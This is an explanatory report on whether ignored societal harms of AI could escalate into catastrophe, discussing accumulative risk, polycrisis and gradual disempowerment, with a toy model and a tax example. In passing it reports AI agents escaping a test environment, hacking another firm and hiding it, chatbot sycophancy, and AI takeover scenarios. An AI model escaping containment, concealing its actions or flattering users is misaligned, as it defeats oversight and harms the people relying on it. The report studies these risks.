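# Could AI threaten humanity if its effects on society are ignored?

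## What does it mean to say that ignored effects of AI could threaten humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to make predictions or decisions, produce text and images, or carry out tasks. More than a billion people talk to AI systems every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up to assess the technology. Employers, police forces and schools also use AI. AI has brought harms as well as benefits, and some researchers argue that these harms could grow to threaten humanity as a whole if people ignore them.

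This danger comes from the everyday use of ordinary AI products, and from the failure of people and governments to deal with the consequences. It does not require a very capable AI system to escape human control and seize power, which is the better-known fear.

### What counts as a societal effect

A societal effect of AI is a change that its use causes in jobs, income, public information, rights, institutions or relationships. The term excludes the effect of one faulty system on one user, such as a chatbot giving somebody bad medical advice. It would include millions of people coming to rely on chatbots for medical advice and no longer checking it.

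AI's effects on work seem to differ between countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. Danish data, however, show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

The "liar's dividend" is a good example of AI's effect on public information. Because convincing fake recordings now exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, even when nobody has fabricated anything.

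Porcha Woodruff's case concerns rights. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), police arrested her for robbery and carjacking after face-recognition software falsely matched her, and held her for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The problem extends beyond her case, since Detroit alone faced three lawsuits of this kind and the underlying technology had a known weakness. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had earlier tested related software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time.

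Personal dependence is the most intimate of the four. A mother told the US Congress that an AI companion had drawn her 14-year-old son into an intense fantasy relationship. When he disclosed severe distress, the chatbot stayed in character and did not suggest professional help, and he later took his own life. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI connects such cases to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which arises because people prefer answers that agree with them. Nearly everyone has that preference, so the problem is not limited to one product or one family.

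### How serious is "serious"?

The phrase "a serious threat" can refer to three quite different things.

In the mildest sense, "threaten humanity" means large but recoverable harm. For example, a country might lose a tenth of its office jobs in a few years, or half its voters might refuse to believe an election result. Millions of people may suffer, but the institutions that could repair the damage still exist.

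*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe across many countries at about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. The threshold counts everyone affected, so mass unemployment could reach it without any deaths. Humanity can still recover from a catastrophe on this scale, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its people.

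An existential catastrophe is human extinction, a collapse without recovery, or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses a very similar definition, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. Under this definition, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might kill fewer people than the Black Death and still be an existential catastrophe.

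Writers also use "existential" more loosely. Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* warns that people who hand their decisions to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. The essay calls this danger existential in a philosophical sense and adds that the species will survive it. Rolling Stone India calls the worsening of racism and sexism an existential concern for the people who live with it. These may be grave harms, but a threat is existential in the sense used here only if it would permanently end humanity's prospects, and neither text claims that.

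### What "ignored" adds

Neglect means failing to measure, prevent or repair a harm when the means to do so exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, so failing to apply such methods is not neglect. The panel is more hopeful about AI governance as a whole. It says that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

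Governments can also neglect AI's effects while appearing to act on them. The panel finds that dozens of governance instruments for AI are already in use around the world, but that their effectiveness is rarely measured. A government can pass a law, announce that it has dealt with a harm, and never find out that the harm continued.

So the argument is conditional. A warning that a dam will fail if nobody maintains it can be true even if the dam stands for centuries because engineers look after it. Likewise, someone can fully accept the warning about AI and still expect no catastrophe.

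If a defender of the argument counts every repaired harm as "not neglected" and every unrepaired one as confirmation, no observation could count against the argument, and we could learn nothing from it about the actual future. To make a claim about that future, the defender must also show that neglect is likely.

### The escalation argument

Laid out in full, the argument that present AI harms could grow or combine into a threat to humanity has four steps:

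1. AI causes several harms to society.
2. These harms grow, or they interact so that one makes another worse.
3. Correction by governments, courts, companies or citizens is too weak or comes too late.
4. The result is catastrophic and permanent.

The conclusion requires all four steps, so its probability is the chance of step 1 multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. If the harms are certain and each of the other three steps has an even chance, the chance of the whole sequence is one in eight. If each of those three has a one-in-ten chance, it is one in a thousand. Nobody has measured these probabilities and the figures are only illustrative, but they show how a person can agree with much of the argument and still think its conclusion unlikely. A sequence that stops before the last step could still do great damage, even causing a catastrophe for many countries.

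The best evidence on whether AI causes harm to society comes from comparing people exposed to AI with similar people who are not, before and after the technology arrives. The American and Danish employment figures support opposite conclusions. Tallies of accidents are weaker evidence. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database shows that AI systems fail and hurt people, but it can't show whether society as a whole is worse off.

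Showing that harms grow and interact is harder, because it requires records over time and across different areas of life. Kasirzadeh describes one possible loop in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Researchers could test for a link between areas by checking whether regions that lost jobs to AI later lost more trust in public institutions than comparable regions did. Finding that job losses and distrust rose together would not be enough, since a recession could cause both. Harms that level off or stay within one area would be evidence against growth or interaction.

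Whether society corrects a harm in time depends on how long an effective repair takes after the first solid warning, and on how fast the harm is growing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late. It also cites a survey of 23 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which national strategies against disinformation were still the exception. However, the panel also mentions a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. Regulators clearly act often, but the number of decisions doesn't establish whether they act fast enough.

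Permanence is the step in the argument with the least direct evidence, since nobody has ever observed the irreversible collapse of a global civilization. Researchers have to reason from how past societies recovered, what survivors would need in order to rebuild, and whether AI could take that away. Grey and Segerie, who take existential risk from AI very seriously, note an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilizations fell without ending humanity by pointing out that today's world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but less clearly a reason to expect a permanent one, because widespread damage can still be repairable and the pandemic did not bring civilization down.

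### How present harms and existential risk became separate subjects

The escalation argument joins two subjects that researchers have mostly studied apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked how people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. AI ethics drew on applied ethics and the social study of technology, and asked whom existing systems hurt. Both became organized fields from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and by 2020 they were openly hostile to each other. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) describes one camp that thought worries about the far future were overblown and another that thought far-future problems were much more important than any nearer ones. The best-known expression of the divide came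 in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn that AI might take control from people. Timnit Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems that power chatbots. (Gebru says that Google fired her; Google says that she resigned.) A CNN interviewer asked Hinton whether he regretted not standing behind whistleblowers like Gebru. He replied that they had "rather different concerns from mine", and that these "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over, according to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. Hinton later told Rolling Stone India that people must also urgently confront bias and discrimination, but he still ranked these below the risk of machines taking over.

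Kasirzadeh cites Hinton's remark as a notable example of the habit of dividing AI's dangers into social and existential ones. According to the escalation argument, the two kinds are not separate, because social dangers might become existential. Few researchers are well placed to test this, since the two kinds are mostly studied in separate fields. In their study of 6,442 conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how 3,536 papers dealt with the other field, and 95.4% did not engage with it in substance. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and 59 tried to connect the two fields. Much of this lack of engagement is probably ordinary specialization, since someone measuring errors in face recognition has no particular reason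 to discuss superintelligence.

### The main positions

People who find escalation plausible fear different outcomes. Some fear accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse without recovery, or a polycrisis, in which interacting harms do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Others fear gradual disempowerment, which could happen without a collapse. As AI replaced people in the economy, culture and the state, humans would slowly lose influence until the loss became irreversible.

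A second group may accept that the harms are real and even growing, but expects societies to correct course. Some history supports this view. Over 60% of the jobs that existed in 2018 were new compared with 1945, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though it adds that good new jobs depend on investment in skills and institutions. The contrast between America and Denmark also supports this view if institutions explain it, because people can change institutions.

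Others hold that the real danger is decisive, meaning one abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system. Kasirzadeh calls this the conventional view of existential risk from AI and cites Bostrom and Ord as examples. Recent events have given this view more weight. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and that a swarm of about 700 AI agents then hacked into another AI firm and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about how likely a real loss of control is.

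Finally, some critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention or resources away from present harms. Fortune (2023) reported this worry in the week Hinton left Google. It also reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was angry that Hinton had not spoken out while he was in a position of power there.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Kasirzadeh, for example, thinks catastrophe could come either abruptly or slowly, and proposes both central oversight of the most advanced AI development and a network of bodies that would watch for harms building up in particular sectors.

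## How could many separate harms add up to a collapse?

### One blow or a slow weakening

Toby Ord, writing for the United Nations' 2020 *Human Development Report*, described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excluded combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that AI would cause a catastrophe in this way. She proposes instead an "accumulative hypothesis", in which smaller harms weaken society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb, repair and adapt to shocks, until a trigger causes it to collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total may do irreversible damage.

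Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than they seem to. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, collects passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* that allow for slow catastrophes. For climate change, Ord places the catastrophe at the point of no return, even if most of the damage comes later. An accumulative collapse would also have such a point, when repair stopped being possible. So Ord and Kasirzadeh can agree on what an existential catastrophe is. She adds a different route to it, in which many ordinary AI systems together cause the catastrophe that one overwhelming system causes in the decisive story.

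Grey and Segerie also divide AI's dangers to whole social systems into decisive and accumulative ones, and they list mass unemployment and the erosion of public knowledge as accumulative.

### How a small failure becomes a large one

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts behave together, to follow a disturbance through four stages: perturbation, spread, amplification and threshold.

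A perturbation is the initial disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. The decisive story has only one perturbation, the arrival of a superintelligent system. In the accumulative story, many AI systems cause small perturbations in different places, most of which would look unimportant.

The disturbance then spreads along connections. A trading error can set off automatic responses from other trading programs, and the failure of one power station can overload its neighbors. Kasirzadeh thinks that a superintelligence could reach every part of society, whereas ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of institutions. But according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, the spread of AI links areas that used to be separate, so a fault in one can set off failures in another. AI can also remove features that stop a failure from spreading. Farms, for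 example, are resilient partly because they can switch between crops and techniques, but a system that optimizes for this year's yield could cause them to lose those alternatives.

Amplification can happen in two ways. In an error cascade, one AI system's mistake becomes the input of a second system, which builds on it. In a feedback loop, the effects of a disturbance make the original disturbance larger. Most systems also contain correcting feedback, which counteracts change. For instance, predators can't multiply forever because they run out of prey. Kasirzadeh's central claim is that correcting feedback weakens as harms pile up, so each new disturbance is more likely than the last to make things worse.

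Finally, the system may reach a threshold beyond which a small additional push causes a large, sudden change. Kasirzadeh compares this to glass shattering under increasing pressure. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers a more instructive example, the banking system before a financial crisis. During decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages led neither to failures nor to stricter rules. The system stayed robust until reserves fell below a certain level. After that, a shock could bring down many banks together, though no single bank had the power to cause this and none needed to intend it.

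The banking example is good evidence that a system can look healthy when it is close to a threshold. But it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, since economies have recovered from financial crises, often after heavy losses.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants help run homes, businesses and cities.

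All of these harms have been growing for years. Fabricated recordings and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves in case somebody is listening. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems also do maintenance and creative work. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but companies resisted the taxes that would have made it large enough to matter. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered one.

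Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts leave billions of people without essential services. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public, so people distrust efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

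Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment, and she assumes nearly all of it, including the job losses, the concentration of wealth, the failure of basic income, the attack and the wars. Parts of the background have precedents. For example, she cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the Polish government's use of spyware against civil society groups. These cases show that democracies sometimes abuse surveillance, but not that surveillance will reach the scale it has in the story or that it would make a blackout harder to survive.

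The trigger is also a strange choice, because the accumulative hypothesis is that a fairly modest shock can bring down a fragile society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a historic disaster even for a society with full employment and trusted institutions. To isolate the effect of the accumulated harms, we would have to imagine the same attack on a healthy version of 2040. If that society would also collapse, the cyberattack is enough to cause the collapse by itself, and the scenario is decisive rather than accumulative. If it would recover, the accumulated harms made the difference. Kasirzadeh does not make this comparison, though she presumably expects the healthy society to do better, since distrust hinders repair in her scenario.

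The step from disorder to permanent collapse is again the weakest. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to expect that blackouts would spread to markets and then to the streets, but she argues that humanity could not recover mainly from the number of things that have gone wrong at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and that some may be able to adapt even after a severe disaster. This makes extinction hard to reach this way, but the survivors might not be able to rebuild a civilization.

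### From separate harms to a polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales makes a similar case with less storytelling. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, dates the word "polycrisis" to 1999. The word now has a fairly exact meaning. A crisis begins when a fast-moving trigger meets a slow-building stress, and crises that happen at the same time form a polycrisis only if they feed one another.

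Bales starts from three assumptions about the coming decades. Power stays divided among many people and institutions, so no single actor dominates the world. Change is fast, but slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools. And no AI agent has unlimited ambitions like those of the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and enters most parts of the economy, the military and scientific research. He doesn't argue for these assumptions, but uses them to set aside the usual takeover story and ask whether a world much like ours could still end in catastrophe.

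His argument then has three claims, which he calls HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

According to HARMS, AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power, though not all of them have to happen. He sensibly requires the divisions between harms to be natural and useful, because otherwise anyone could make the list longer by counting Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as two separate harms.

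This is the best supported of the three claims, and the evidence for parts of it has grown since he wrote. In February 2025 he described the hacking abilities of language models as rudimentary. Only 18 months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another AI firm.

INTERACTION is the claim that these harms will do much more damage together than separately. One could argue for this by showing how particular harms worsen each other. For instance, hackers might steal the designs of AI-developed weapons, or people who feel left behind by rising inequality might be easier to deceive. Bales prefers the more general argument that if some harms weaken society's ability to respond to problems of any kind, every other harm will do more damage. He describes four ways this could happen.

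The first is a broken social contract. Drawing on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales argues that when inequality rises, more people try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and get a share of power. There are not enough places for them all, and those who fail may try to overthrow the system, with support from others whom inequality has alienated. The conflict can lead to chronic instability or attempted coups, and it leaves the state less able to act.

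Society can also run out of capacity, because responding to each harm takes money, staff and attention that other problems need. At its peaks, COVID-19 left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. After repeated disasters, people may become defeatist and stop making good use of the resources they still have.

Third, elites may be insulated from the damage. If an AI failure shuts down a public hospital, rich people can go to a private one, and if unrest spreads, they can live in gated communities. The people with the most power to fix a problem may then be the last to notice it and have the least reason to care.

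Finally, disinformation can lead people to believe false things and distrust reliable sources. AI is also changing society so fast that it would be hard to stay informed even without disinformation. People may then fail to agree on what society's problems are, and so never debate solutions.

All four mechanisms are believable, and most have support from outside the study of AI. But that support concerns what severe inequality, exhaustion or distrust does to a society, and it doesn't show how much of each AI will cause.

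CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three main routes, in which a few people or states gain lasting control, AI systems gradually take over society's decisions, or AI seizes power from a society too weak to resist. He calls all three speculative. Unlike the ending of Kasirzadeh's scenario, none of them requires civilization to collapse. A permanent dictatorship may have a very strong government, which creates some tension with INTERACTION, since INTERACTION depends on governments becoming weaker. Bales replies that state capacity could fall in some countries while it rises in others, or that it could fall first, allowing an authoritarian coup. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument.

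### What a threshold would mean for neglect

A toy model can show how two survivable harms might produce a collapse. The model and its numbers were invented for this report and do not come from Kasirzadeh or Bales.

Let C be a society's capacity to deal with problems, where 1 is full capacity and 0 is none. Each year it changes by

0.4 × C × (1 − C) − h

The first part of the formula is repair, and h is the damage that AI harms do each year. Repair is slow when C is close to 1, because little is broken, and when C is close to 0, because society has few working institutions to make repairs. It is fastest at C = 0.5, where it adds 0.1 to C each year.

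Suppose one harm does 0.055 of damage a year. Capacity falls to about 0.84, where repair balances the damage, and the society can continue at that lower level indefinitely. A different harm of the same size would have the same result on its own. If both occur together, the damage is 0.11 a year, which is more than repair can offset at any level of C, so C falls from 0.84 to zero in about 38 years. The combined loss is much larger than the sum of the losses each harm would cause alone, which is what Bales means by INTERACTION.

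Now suppose the government can reduce the total damage. The table gives the smallest reduction that would stop the decline, depending on when the government makes it.

| Years since both harms began | Capacity (C) | Cut in total harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | just over 9% |
| 10 | 0.59 | just over 9% |
| 20 | 0.48 | just over 9% |
| 25 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 35 | 0.20 | 41% |

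A cut of one tenth prevents the collapse only if it is made within about the first 22 years. After that, the same cut only delays the collapse. Even when the cut comes in time, capacity settles at 0.55 instead of returning to 0.84.

Capacity drops quickly at first, then by only about 0.01 a year between years 10 and 25, and then quickly again. Someone looking at the figures in year 20 could reasonably conclude that the worst was over and that society was adjusting, even though the easy remedy was about to stop working. Separate agencies could also miss the danger if each studied only one harm, because each could correctly report that its own harm was tolerable.

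Even careful people can neglect slow harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why these harms get less attention than sudden ones. First, there is no single striking event. Second, it is hard to say what caused the harm. If somebody becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may have turned to it out of loneliness. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, over what period and against what baseline, whereas they can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot. Li and colleagues also warn against treating all repeated use as harmful, since studies of AI companions have found that they reduce loneliness for a while.

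The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions, above all that a society needs capacity to rebuild capacity. If repair instead depended only on how much capacity was missing, the formula would be 0.4 × (1 − C) − h, and the same two harms would bring capacity down to about 0.73 and leave it there. There would be no threshold and no collapse, and a late remedy would work as well as an early one.

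*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) reaches the same central point with a more developed model. Adaptive capacity is people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which they maintain by exploring and experimenting for themselves. They do this less when AI gives them the answers. In the paper's worked example, where AI use ranges from 0 to 1, capacity can no longer remain stable at a high level once AI use passes about 0.58. If capacity then falls far enough, it keeps falling even after people stop using AI altogether, and only deliberate retraining can restore it. People may not notice the decline, because they can still do familiar tasks well.

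This result also depends on the assumption that a weak ability is disproportionately hard to rebuild, for instance because the mentors have gone. Without that assumption, recovery in Battu's model is smooth. And if AI encourages people to explore, for example by suggesting competing hypotheses, using more of it raises capacity in the model. Battu has not fitted the model to data, so we can't use it to determine which of these cases we are in.

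The toy model has other limits. Its two harms are just past the threshold for collapse, and if each were 0.045, capacity would settle at about 0.66 instead of falling to zero. The model treats zero capacity as permanent, so it can't be evidence that a real collapse would be permanent. It also keeps the damage constant for decades while society falls apart, which amounts to assuming that nobody would react. Judging whether that neglect is realistic requires looking at how societies have actually behaved.

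### Is the argument too complex to use?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her account is too complicated to be useful. If catastrophe could come from thousands of small disruptions interacting over decades, perhaps nobody could track them or predict where they lead. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex, and we can use an account that reflects this to work out what to monitor, such as critical thresholds, combined effects and early signs of instability. The paperclip story is simpler but leaves out most of how AI interacts with society.

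This reply is only partly successful, because an account can be realistic and still be impossible to apply. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that much work remains. Researchers have yet to locate the thresholds, simulate the process on a computer, or develop methods for calculating how small risks combine. In the toy model, a society survives total damage of 0.099 a year but collapses at 0.11, so a forecaster would have to measure both damage and repair to within about 10%. No one can measure a society's capacity anywhere near that precisely.

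Societal resilience is difficult even to define. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier framework that divides it into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to a risk, such as poor public health. Coping capacity covers the resources for dealing with a shock immediately, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including public policies. The framework's developers tried it on Australia, and Simons and colleagues adapted it to companies and applied it to Microsoft's public documents. Those documents can show what tools and safeguards a company offers, but not whether society would cope better in an emergency.

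Simons and colleagues also stress that resilience always means resilience to something specific. A country with excellent hospitals may have very poor defenses against cyberattacks, so a single number like C leaves out most of what a government would need to know.

Still, a warning can be useful without a precise forecast. A system usually takes longer to recover from small shocks as it gets closer to a threshold. In the toy model, a society without any AI harm repairs half the damage from a small extra shock in 1.7 years. With one harm it takes 2.6 years, and with total damage of 0.099 it takes 17 years. Researchers could look for the same pattern in real institutions without knowing where the threshold is. They could check whether courts take longer to clear each new backlog, or whether power companies take longer to restore service after similar storms. Regulators already do something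 comparable, as Vredenburgh points out, when they run stress tests to see whether a bank could survive a sudden shock.

But slower recovery could have other causes, such as a cut in the court budget. And the warning might not come in time if a large new harm arrived suddenly, as the second harm does in the toy model.

The complexity objection therefore succeeds against any claim to know how close society is to collapse. It is much weaker against the claim that interactions between harms deserve study, because a process can be dangerous even if we can't predict it.

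### Is plausibility enough?

Bales claims that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study, though not that it is likely. He compares his approach to NASA's. Its engineers consider how a space mission could go badly wrong before it begins, without waiting for proof that a particular failure will occur.

Bales has probably established this modest claim, but the comparison with NASA makes his argument seem a little stronger than it is. Engineers can learn how often valves fail by testing them until they break. No one can test a society this way, and a list of possible failures without failure rates gives little idea of how worried to be. Because Bales defends his three claims one at a time, the earlier point about multiplying probabilities applies to them too.

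A bigger limitation is that he deliberately sets aside effects that could offset the harms. He mentions that AI may help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, that it can detect disinformation, and that it might make governments more capable. He also notes that harms can interact in helpful ways. For instance, a dramatic AI accident might persuade a government to regulate AI carefully, which could reduce other harms. He leaves these effects out because he wants to describe the worst scenarios, in which he expects the harms to dominate.

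That is a reasonable way to describe a worst case, but it can't show how likely that case is. The same method would produce an alarming polycrisis model for almost any important technology. Cars brought crashes, pollution, dependence on oil and the decline of whole trades, and one could easily describe ways these made each other worse. A full assessment would have to weigh the benefits too, as Bales himself says.

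In the toy model, if AI made institutions a quarter better at repair, raising the 0.4 in the formula to 0.5, the two harms that caused a collapse would leave capacity stable at about 0.67. An improvement of just over a tenth would be enough to prevent the collapse. But if insulated elites stopped bothering to fix things and repair fell to half its original speed, a single harm of 0.055 would cause a collapse. This suggests that the outcome could depend on whether AI strengthens or weakens a society's ability to repair itself, and Bales examines only one of those possibilities.

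He could reply that when so much is at stake, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies precaution. Vredenburgh identifies a difficulty with this. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that have a significant chance of causing very serious harm. In an accumulative process, no single decision has such a chance. One more hospital or bank that adopts an AI system adds almost nothing to the danger and may do a lot of good, so the principle would allow it. If we apply the principle to all of these decisions together, it may well favor caution. But the principle doesn't specify whether to apply it to single decisions or to all of them together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the wider view, given how they have handled climate change.

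## How could people lose influence without any collapse?

People could lose control of their future even without the blackouts, riots and war that end Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm". Shops would stay open, parliaments would pass budgets and the economy would grow, but human choices would have less and less effect on what happened. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this danger. In its scenario, companies, officials and audiences find, in one area after another, that a machine does the job better or more cheaply than a person. This does not require an AI system to rebel or try to seize power.

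Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for gradual disempowerment to be permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic way of getting it back. A country that let machines run its hospitals and courts, but could take them back within a few years, would meet only the first condition. Both conditions could hold while people remained numerous and well off. Officials might keep their formal authority after losing the power to change anything, so the point of no return could be hard to notice.

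### Why institutions serve people at all

People have explicit control over institutions when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions can't function without them. A factory owner who cares nothing for the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a dictator still needs soldiers who will obey.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. If machines can take people's place, people lose the implicit influence that comes from being needed. Their explicit influence, such as voting and buying, may then weaken too, because they have nothing else to bargain with.

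"Only" is probably too strong, because rich countries look after many people who are too old or too ill to work. A defender of the premise could reply that these people have working relatives who vote, and that most voters expect to be old one day. That is fair, but it also means that nobody has observed a society in which almost no one was needed, so we can't learn from history whether compassion and law would be enough in one.

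### The economy

Most people's influence over the economy comes from their work. Employers need their labor and pay for it, and companies have to sell what workers want to buy with their wages.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced moved to other tasks. Workers could not do this if AI could do the new tasks too. A company that kept its human staff would then have higher costs than its rivals and lose business to them, so even an owner who liked employing people would feel pressure to stop. The evidence on whether AI is already reducing employment is mixed, but the argument is about systems much more capable than today's.

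In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people would get richer but their share of the economy would shrink. If everyone's income doubled while the economy grew tenfold, the human share would fall to a fifth of what it was. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs. The first could lead to the second because some resources are scarce. Companies that run AI might outbid people for land and electricity, so that a family with twice its former income could no longer afford a house.

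David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, goes further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast. He suggests that the resources that support one person might instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior, and that keeping a "legacy human" could start to look irresponsible. This scenario is much more speculative than the point about wages, because it requires people to accept that simulated beings have moral claims and that these claims outweigh their own.

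### Culture

Until recently, people made every song, joke and political slogan, and these spread only if other people cared to repeat them. This loosely tied culture to human interests. A belief or practice that badly hurts its followers tends to lose them, though smoking and destructive cults show that this can take a long time.

AI weakens people's influence over culture because it can both make culture and choose what people see. AI systems write articles, compose music and keep people company, and recommendation algorithms select what appears on people's screens. An idea could spread because it holds attention, or because AI systems tend to repeat it, whether or not it benefits anyone. Eventually, people would still read, watch and argue, but they would have little part in forming the values their children picked up.

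*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture. Culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state so, on this account, bad culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic regulation, then to faster adoption of AI, which damages culture further. The paper adds that social media algorithms have already radicalized politics, shifted elections and eroded trust within a decade, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is too early to support so broad a claim. Bales, by contrast, thinks it plausible that disinformation campaigns had little effect on election results up to early 2025.

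*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* offers a reason for optimism. People who choose cultural products that help them flourish will visibly do well and gain status, and others will copy them, including later generations. This should work when the benefits are quick and easy to see, as with a friend who sleeps better after deleting an app, but less well when the damage takes decades or when everybody has the same habit, so there is nobody to compare with.

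### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey the law without constant force. This gives citizens some leverage, because they can strike or emigrate, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

AI could reduce all of these needs at once. AI companies could supply the revenue, software could do the paperwork, and drones and automated surveillance could do much of the work of soldiers and police. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical result around 2049. Elections still take place and representatives still vote, but they approve recommendations from AI systems, where the real decisions happen. Voters could replace every politician without changing any policy. The scenario shows why counting elections would be a poor way to measure human influence, but it is not evidence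 that this will happen.

### A worked example: taxes on wages and taxes on AI profits

A hypothetical country has a national income of 1,000 billion dollars, of which 600 billion goes to workers as wages and 400 billion to owners as profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles national income, but wages fall to 200 billion and profits, now mostly from AI, rise to 1,800 billion.

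| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits (20%) | 80 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government is richer than before but depends far less on workers. Before the change, if half the workers had gone on strike, the government would have lost 90 billion in wage taxes, more than a third of its revenue, and profits would also have fallen because companies could not operate. After the change, the same strike would cost the government 30 billion, or 7% of its revenue.

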